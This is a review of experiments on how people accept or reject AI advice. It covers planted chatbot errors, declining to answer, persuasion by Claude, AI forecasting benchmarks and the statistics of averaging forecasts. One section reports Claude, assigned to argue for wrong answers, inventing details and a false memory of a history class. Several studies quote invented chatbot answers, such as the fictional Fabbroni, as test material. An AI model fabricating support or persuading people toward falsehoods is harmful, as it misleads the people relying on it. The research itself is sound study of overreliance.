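| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 72 |
| Cautious | 49 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 67 |
| Discerning | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 81 |

The trusting and cautious people are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The cautious person accepts nine fewer wrong answers but also rejects 14 more right ones, and so scores five points lower. Caution would be the better approach only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

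### A quiz with invented answers

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 196 students a quiz of 30 four-option questions on subjects such as physics, history and psychology. The quiz was about as hard as a final-year university course. Seventy-six students had no AI, and the other 120 had a simulated chatbot that gave wrong answers to nine randomly chosen questions. Each wrong answer was one of the four options.

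The researchers used commercial chatbots to prepare the replies, asking them for incorrect answers that sounded plausible. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The right reply named the architect Julia Morgan, while the wrong one credited Giancarlo Fabbroni, supposedly a struggling Italian immigrant who had worked on it in secret and died penniless.

Some students got these replies in a neutral tone, and others got versions with polite phrases such as "with respect". Everyone found out after each question whether their own answer was right.

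| Measure | No AI | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| Right answers accepted | – | 91% | 89% |
| Invented answers accepted | – | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | – | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Bias (c) | – | −1.17 | −0.82 |

The last four rows are calculated from the paper's published averages, and they differ a lot from the figures it reports. For the neutral chatbot, the paper gives a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, but these seem to be shares of all 30 questions. The chatbot was wrong on 30% of the questions, so students accepted 83% of its invented answers (25% divided by 30%), not the 25% that the paper's figure suggests.

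The polite group's results confirm this. If the published figures of 62% and 20% were true rates, the group's score could be at most 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 67%, but it was 69%. The paper's sensitivity and bias scores match those calculated from the undivided figures, so they make the students look slightly cautious when in fact they accepted nearly everything.

The researchers chose at random which nine questions the chatbot would answer wrongly, so the unaided score of 39% is a fair comparison for those questions. Students with the neutral chatbot got only about 13% of them right, about two thirds fewer than they would have without it. They still did far better overall than students without AI. The neutral chatbot would have helped as long as it was right more than about a third of the time, assuming students still did as well when it was right and as badly when it was wrong.

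Accepting nearly everything was also a sensible strategy. Students who always agreed with the chatbot, which was right 70% of the time, would have scored slightly higher than either group did.

Pak and colleagues suggest that polite replies made students pay more attention, since the polite group found the quiz more mentally demanding. But the rewording may also have made some of the false information easier to spot. The polite reply about Fabbroni ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which hints at doubt, while the polite reply about Morgan contained nothing similar.

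### When people can decline to answer

The students had to choose an option, so they couldn't say that they didn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Stronger models from 2026 often got these questions right, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but not how often chatbots give it.

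In the second and third experiments, some people gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third, they received a reminder of this before every question.

| Experiment | Declined: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second, no money at stake | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Second, money at stake | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
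| Third, no money at stake | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Third, money at stake | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |

People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer, and they gave correct answers about a third to three fifths as often as people without it. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

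In the third experiment, having money at stake made people more careful about the advice. They asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were right. But they still accepted too much. They would have lost nothing by declining every time, whereas if the percentages in the table count all six questions, they lost about half a cent per question without the AI and six cents with it.

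In a fourth experiment, people saw the AI's advice without asking for it. With no money at stake, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing to consult the AI.

### Explanations and clarifying questions

Some features of a chatbot's replies change how readily people accept them without helping people judge whether they are right. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations increased participants' reliance on GPT-4o but not their accuracy. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case. The researchers did not plant its errors, but they knew which predictions were wrong and could analyse them separately. GPT-4o was right about 68% of the time on students and 72% to 76%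 on incomes.

A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Only the neutral explanations increased reliance by a statistically significant amount. Extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Reliance rose on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. An equal rise would still improve accuracy if the AI were usually right. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often in both cases, they gain 3.5 points where it is right and lose 1.5 where it is wrong, a net gain of two points. With 80 people seeing each kind of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. It is better evidence that explanations didn't help people tell right predictions from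 wrong ones than that explanations had no effect on accuracy.

The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the full text had appeared. Of the people who saw only the AI's prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 24% of those who saw the most persuasive explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

Clarifying questions similarly made people more willing to accept an assistant's plans. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people considered an assistant's plans for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. The stated requirements stayed on screen beside the chat, and two of the three plans each broke one of them. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences.

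People accepted 61% of the correct plans and 39% of the faulty ones unchanged without these questions, and 76% and 52% with them. By the formulas above, sensitivity rose only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.66, while bias went from zero to −0.38. People who had answered the questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

People accepted 60% of the plans with a fault in a part that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. An example of the first kind is a plan that respects someone's wish to install the lock themselves but has it arrive after the deadline. People may have assumed that the assistant had followed the requirement because they had seen it follow their preference. Acceptance is only a rough measure of whether people missed the fault, because some asked for changes as a matter of taste.

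### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

An assistant can also argue for its answers in conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz that tested how much harm or good this does. Schoenegger, who led the 2023 forecasting experiment, helped to run it. Of the 1,242 people recruited, 180 took the quiz alone, 354 took it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 354 took it while chatting with a human persuader. The remaining 354 were the persuaders.

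Each quiz had ten questions with two options. Some were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some were forecasts about share prices, the weather and the like. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The 50 most persuasive persuaders won £10 each, as did the most accurate quiz takers.

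In the table, the average assumes that half the advice is truthful and half deceptive.

| Quiz takers | Accuracy, truthful advice | Accuracy, deceptive advice | Average accuracy | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 70.2% | 66.5 |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 75.3 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 78.9 |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. People got both kinds of advice equally often, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but their confidence still rose by 12 points. With effects of this size, Claude's advice would raise accuracy overall only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

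Claude's style may explain part of its advantage. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did and hedged less. It also made up supporting details. When arguing that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*, it wrote that the ship was HMS *Endeavour* and that it remembered learning this in a history of science class. But in a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 used even more of these words and was less persuasive overall than Claude, so a confident style can't be the whole explanation.

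The effects were smaller on forecasts. Without the forecasting questions, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy by about 14 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by about 19. Forecasts made up about a third of each quiz, so the results with and without them imply a gain of roughly nine points and a loss of roughly seven on forecasts alone.

This doesn't mean that people resist bad advice better when they forecast. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so "truthful" advice meant arguing that the trend of the previous two weeks would continue. It did on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, but on the other four the "deceptive" advice pointed towards the right answer. By the same kind of calculation, people followed about 57% of Claude's deceptive advice on forecasts, compared with 40% on the other questions. They may therefore be easier to mislead about the future, although some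 would have bet against the trend without any advice.

### Which errors people notice

Whether people notice an error depends partly on what kind it is. Random errors vary from one reply to the next, so asking again can expose them. The 2022 exam experiment included a reset button for this purpose. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments in this area, including the difficult quiz, in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They report that people rely less on wrong answers that contain noticeable inconsistencies.

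A consistent bias pushes every answer in the same direction, as with the bad forecasting assistant, whose numbers were all too high. Asking again gives a similar answer, and each answer may look reasonable on its own. People need to compare the assistant's answers with outcomes or an outside figure to find the bias, and forecasters often get neither until it is too late.

A confident fabrication is an invented claim with convincing details, such as the story about Fabbroni. People are bad at noticing these unless they already know the answer. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, each of 21 people saw one plan that broke one of their requirements and another that misstated a fact from a source. Six noticed the broken requirement, but only one noticed the false fact. They could find the broken requirement by rereading the requirements on the screen, but they had to open the source to find the false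 fact. Even in the main experiment, people opened sources for fewer than half of the plans.

People are better at spotting errors when that is their main task than when they are also trying to finish a quiz or plan a trip with a chatbot. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people trying to recognise invented content were right on 84% of 120 items. They found false relationships between things slightly easier to spot than false attributes.

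Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 experiments in their main table look at reliance, but only six look at checking and two at doubt. When someone accepts a wrong answer, it is therefore often unclear whether they never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

Zheng and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People had accepted the faulty part of a plan 92% of the time when they had noticed nothing wrong, 90% when they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 24% when they said they had noticed the specific fault. Vague doubt made almost no difference, though people's memory of what they noticed may be unreliable once they have heard the answer.

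### Does seeing an error make people more discerning?

Someone who catches an assistant's error might learn what kind of mistake to look for, or might trust the assistant less in general. In signal-detection terms, learning would raise sensitivity, while general distrust would only change bias.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found clear evidence of distrust. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding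 what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids, but by much less than they lowered the tool's apparent value. Assuming people expected the tool to work as well for them as in the demonstration, they bid far too little for the most reliable tool and only slightly too little for the least reliable one. They may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, or disliked the risk of losing money.

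The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they are surprising. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But an average bid measures general trust. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on complex diagrams might bid high for simple ones and low for complex ones, and still average the same as someone who had learned nothing.

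In the persuasion quiz, people seemed to become more discerning. Their compliance with Claude fell over the ten questions only when it argued for the wrong answer. Compliance was also lower after people had seen through a wrong argument (60.5% against 72.6%). However, general distrust could produce much the same pattern. People who know an answer will choose it even if they distrust the adviser recommending it, so distrust reduces agreement with wrong advice more than with right advice. Looking only at questions that people couldn't answer by themselves would separate the two explanations better.

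People who see an AI make errors don't always come to distrust it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors.

Warnings also seem to change attitudes more than judgement. Blanchard and colleagues describe one experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another experiment, a standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words sometimes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better. Across three kinds of task, people who read them caught more of the system's errors and relied on it more appropriately.

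## When the AI alone forecasts as well as professionals

GPT-4, the model family behind the 2023 forecasting experiment, forecast poorly on its own. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as the best people. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, and a public contest, the Metaculus Cup.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. P-values this high are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

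Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July, Cassi's system had become the first to rank above them on the platform questions. The Institute considers these a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events.

However, the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been forecasting later events. To compare them, the Institute adjusts for question difficulty, which on market questions means subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, analysed the published data in *The Copier Line*. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and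 the market 0.100, a lead of 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's lead over the market on its own questions was 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040), and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

Forecasters also saw a market price for each of these questions, ten days old by the time forecasts were due. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. The superforecasters, who also had the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. Most AI systems therefore added nothing to the market's forecast, and even the best added only a few points.

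Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than if they had copied the price they were given. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did worse than that price, but the test behind this figure used the price on the day forecasts were due, which nobody had seen.

The Institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old baseline. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison.

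### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

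For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 59.8%, they score about −0.3.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
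| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from those two figures. It is wide enough that either team could be several points better, so the narrower gap in summer is not evidence of further progress since spring. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be explained by chance.

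Only a team of the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

The Metaculus Cup is open to the public. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to an *Economist* article republished by the Hindustan Times. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The result is weaker evidence about professionals, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the best available. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for longest, which favours software that can update its forecasts day and night.

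### Specialised systems and ordinary chatbots

Most of these systems differ from the assistants people usually consult. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as ordinary models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. A system from the company FutureSearch was asked for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final forecast.

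Someone using a chatbot may get a single answer to a loosely worded question, perhaps without any search. Metaculus's own bots are closer to this than the specialised systems are, although they still get a precisely worded question and a news search, and combine five attempts. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best of them came 18th of 173. A similar bot had come second of 96 a year earlier, so the specialised systems seem to have pulled ahead. Part of the difference may come from the underlying models, because Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, while nearly all the leading developers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

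A model's settings also affect how well it forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version of all eight did better. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points above the average for Metaculus's own bots when it reasoned for longer, compared with 4.6 for the standard version.

Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems and will match top forecasters by the end of 2026. Even if that is right, people using these models may not get forecasts that good. In *ChatBench*, people often failed to get a correct answer from a model that reliably gave one when researchers asked it the full question.

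### A second comparison for assisted people

A person can now forecast better with an AI assistant than without one and still do worse than the assistant alone. Comparing people with and without the assistant, which was the natural focus when assistants forecast badly, is therefore no longer enough. Suppose someone has an average Brier score of 0.20 unaided and 0.14 with an AI that scores 0.10 by itself. The person benefits from the AI, but an employer who could have used the AI's forecasts unchanged gets a score 0.04 worse by involving the person. The largest group of chatbot users in Ming's pilot was in this person's position.

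Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that comparing assisted people with unaided people still matters where a person has to make the decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the AI could be used alone, and the review is the best evidence on how often people improve on its performance.

The review covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people assisted by AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the unaided person and the AI alone, but the result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When unaided people were better, assisted people scored 0.46 above them. When the AI was better, assisted people scored 0.54 below the AI but 0.74 above unaided people.

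Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The accounting identity gives another reason, which is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Both explanations imply that people can gain from working with an AI while it is weaker than they are, and then worsen its performance once it is stronger. But the review compared different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and participants, and it didn't follow any task as the AI improved.

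The type of task mattered too. Assisted people did 0.27 worse than the better of the two when choosing among fixed options. They did 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Forecasting a yes-or-no event is closer to choosing among fixed options.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings are mostly about that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their combined results were 0.22 better than those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

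The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis, adds some support for dividing the work. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, their combined results compared more favourably with those of people alone and with those of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. As in 2024, AI help improved people's performance most when the AI alone did better than people alone.

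### Predicting which projects will raise money

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) studied a forecasting task on which AI had a large advantage. The task was to rank 30 technology projects, all raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter in autumn 2025, by how much they would raise. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the amount raised so far.

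Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and its ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. A group of 346 managers made three comparisons each from the same set of 870, and the researchers pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without technology.

The table shows how closely each ranking matched the final one. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and random guessing would average 0.

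| Ranking | Correlation with actual result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor, merged | 0.67 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, merged | 0.77 | – |

The paper also puts the best investor's share of correctly ordered pairs at 60%, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 much better.

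Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a better ranking than the investor's but a worse one than Gemini's. Merging two strong models' rankings gave the highest correlation, although the gain over Gemini alone could be due to chance. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes a better AI forecast less accurate by adding human judgement.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test people working with an AI assistant. Nobody saw the model's ranking or could decide when to follow it. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, using simple rules that couldn't account for which projects the investor knew most about. The use of summaries also prevented people from contributing by finding information the model didn't have.

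The best scores make AI's lead over people look more certain than it is. The difference between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, and the researchers identified Gemini as the best model only after seeing the results. The average correlation for all 19 models, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.51, only slightly above the best investor's 0.45. Some well-regarded models, including Claude, did poorly. Someone choosing a model in advance might not have picked Gemini, although it was again among the strongest on a second set of 26 projects.

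The managers look far better when judged by how much money their top five projects raised. This matters because an investor cares most about finding the few projects that raise a lot. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Several models scored about as well as the managers. However, the measure depends heavily on one project, which raised about $482,000, roughly 41% of the total for the five most successful. Leaving that project out of the top five was enough to produce a low score.

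### What professionals may still add

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, wants people and AI to work together. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, says the company expects people to keep an advantage where data are scarce and circumstances are changing. *Not So Fast*, its July reply to the ForecastBench announcement, objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep updating their forecasts, and research on earlier tournaments found that teams beat individuals. The company always involves people in its work for clients, where it hasn't found AI to be as accurate as people, though it says the sample is small.

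FutureEval answers some of these objections. Its professionals are forecasting now, they can discuss each question, and the bots can't copy them. Even so, the professionals' lead has almost gone. Good Judgment pointed out in July that Metaculus's professionals had won by a large margin, but that was before Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring results in September. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, however, so its results can't show who forecasts better over several years.

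Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Superforecasters did better. Before a cut in September 2025, they put its chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. This is little evidence of better judgement, because moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 when the event happens, and would have worsened it by far more if the cut hadn't come.

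Others expect people to matter less and less. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, discusses how far AI forecasters still need human supervision. The author used to think that judgement based on experience gave people an important advantage, but now thinks that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. The AI can still be overconfident, misapply probability or fail to open a web page, but people make the first two mistakes too.

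*The Economist*'s article in the Hindustan Times similarly predicts that the balance between people and AI will shift, leaving people mainly to collect information in the real world. Cost and speed may hasten that shift. A prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For most questions, a small gain in accuracy wouldn't justify the extra cost, and someone with an hour to decide couldn't wait a week.

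Contests between professionals and bots can't settle the dispute, partly because the professionals may already be using AI. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters use it for research and analysis, and Metaculus mentions no rule against it when describing its method. If the professionals in FutureEval use AI, the contest has been comparing assisted people with AI alone, and the near tie is weak evidence of how well professionals would do unaided. A direct test would give professionals an AI's forecast, let them revise it, and score the original and the revision on the same questions. Good Judgment cites no such test in its case for combining people and AI.

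People may have more to add on conditional forecasts, which are rare in these contests. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI has improved but still trails the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test.

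Forecasts of AI progress are a different kind of exception, because people and AI have made the same mistake. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question in mathematics) by the end of the year. Alexander lists this among a series of forecasts that were too cautious. A professional who reviewed the AI's 5% would probably not have changed it.

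## Combining answers when everyone used the same assistant

Forecasters often average their answers because errors in different directions cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as the 5% chance that both people and AI gave of a Millennium Prize Problem being solved. When many people consult the same assistant, it can therefore make each of them more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate.

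### Why averaging works and when it stops working

Suppose n people forecast the same quantities, and each person's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum produces n terms in which one person's error multiplies itself, each averaging σ², and n(n − 1) terms in which two people's errors multiply each other, each averaging ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

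mean squared error of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Independent forecasters would have a mean squared error of σ²/n, so the group is worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
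|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If everyone also tends to forecast too high by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias at all.

Disagreement alone doesn't make a group accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates. Forecasts of 130, 150 and 170 are widely spread, but if the true value is 100, their average is 50 too high.

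A less accurate forecaster can improve a group if their errors differ enough from the others'. Suppose one forecaster typically misses by 10 points and another by 15. Giving the weaker one a little weight helps if the correlation between their errors is below 10/15, or 0.67. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was only the third most accurate AI model but the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its errors were less correlated with the other models'.

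### How one assistant's error spreads

Suppose each person's final forecast is

(1 − w) × own view + w × assistant's forecast,

where w is the weight the person gives the assistant. The error of the group's average is then

(1 − w) × average of people's own errors + w × assistant's error.

If people's own errors are independent, the average of those errors shrinks as the group grows, but the error they share from the assistant stays the same. If people give the assistant's answer a weight (w) of 0.55, an assistant that is 20 points too high makes the group's average answer 11 points too high, however many people take part.

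The table assumes that people's own errors are independent and typically 30 points in size.

| Forecast | Typical error before advice | Typical error after advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30.0 | 17.4 |
| Average of 5 people | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average of 6 people | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| Average of 100 people | 3.0 | 11.1 |

The advice cuts each person's error by 42%, but it makes the average of 100 people almost four times less accurate. In this example, groups of six or more do better without the advice. The 2023 forecasting experiment may have shown the same effect. Its bad assistant helped the average person but made the group median worse when one question was excluded.

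The weight of 0.55 comes from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, in which 69 people played city managers for a university course assignment. They forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecasts. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from different sources. People gave a weight of 0.55 to a "personal AI", 0.65 to the city's own AI system and 0.55 to a human expert. Each source advised on different tasks, in a fixed order, so the labels may not explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the personal AI is wide, from 0.36 to 0.70.

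Cases where the advice was far from the person's first forecast influence these estimates most. Averaging each person's own weight on the advice instead gives 0.41 for the personal AI, so the 20-point error would shift the group's average by 8.2 points.

The assistant's error also affects the group's average less when some people don't consult it. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but in only 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many ran out of time. If half of a large group sees the advice and gives it a weight of 0.55, the 20-point error shifts the group's average by 5.5 points.

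### Do different assistants make different errors?

Having people consult different assistants helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Each model gave only a number, without searching or explaining its reasoning. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, and the average barely changed when questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were removed.

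By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models with this correlation. If a large group split evenly among three such assistants, each typically wrong by 20 points, the error left in the group's average would fall only from 11 points to about 10. With three independent assistants, it would fall to 6.4.

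All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Correlation doesn't measure constant biases like these, but averaging the models would still leave forecasts about 11 points too high. Forecasters can estimate such a bias from past questions and correct for it.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' mistakes had in common. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, although neither is biased towards yes or no. Two forecasters who always gave the true probability would also have perfectly correlated errors, because chance would affect them both equally.

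We can roughly separate avoidable errors from chance. The variance of each model's errors was about 0.16, and chance probably accounted for no more than 0.084 of that, which was the Metaculus crowd's Brier score. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance (the average product of two models' errors, after removing their average biases) leaves a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between avoidable errors was probably between 0.5 and 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to 1.2 to 1.5 independent ones. Some of that correlation may arise because the models couldn't search, so they all lacked news that the crowd had.

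Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. A fair comparison would measure people's errors on the same questions, because chance affects their errors too.

### Has AI already changed human forecasts?

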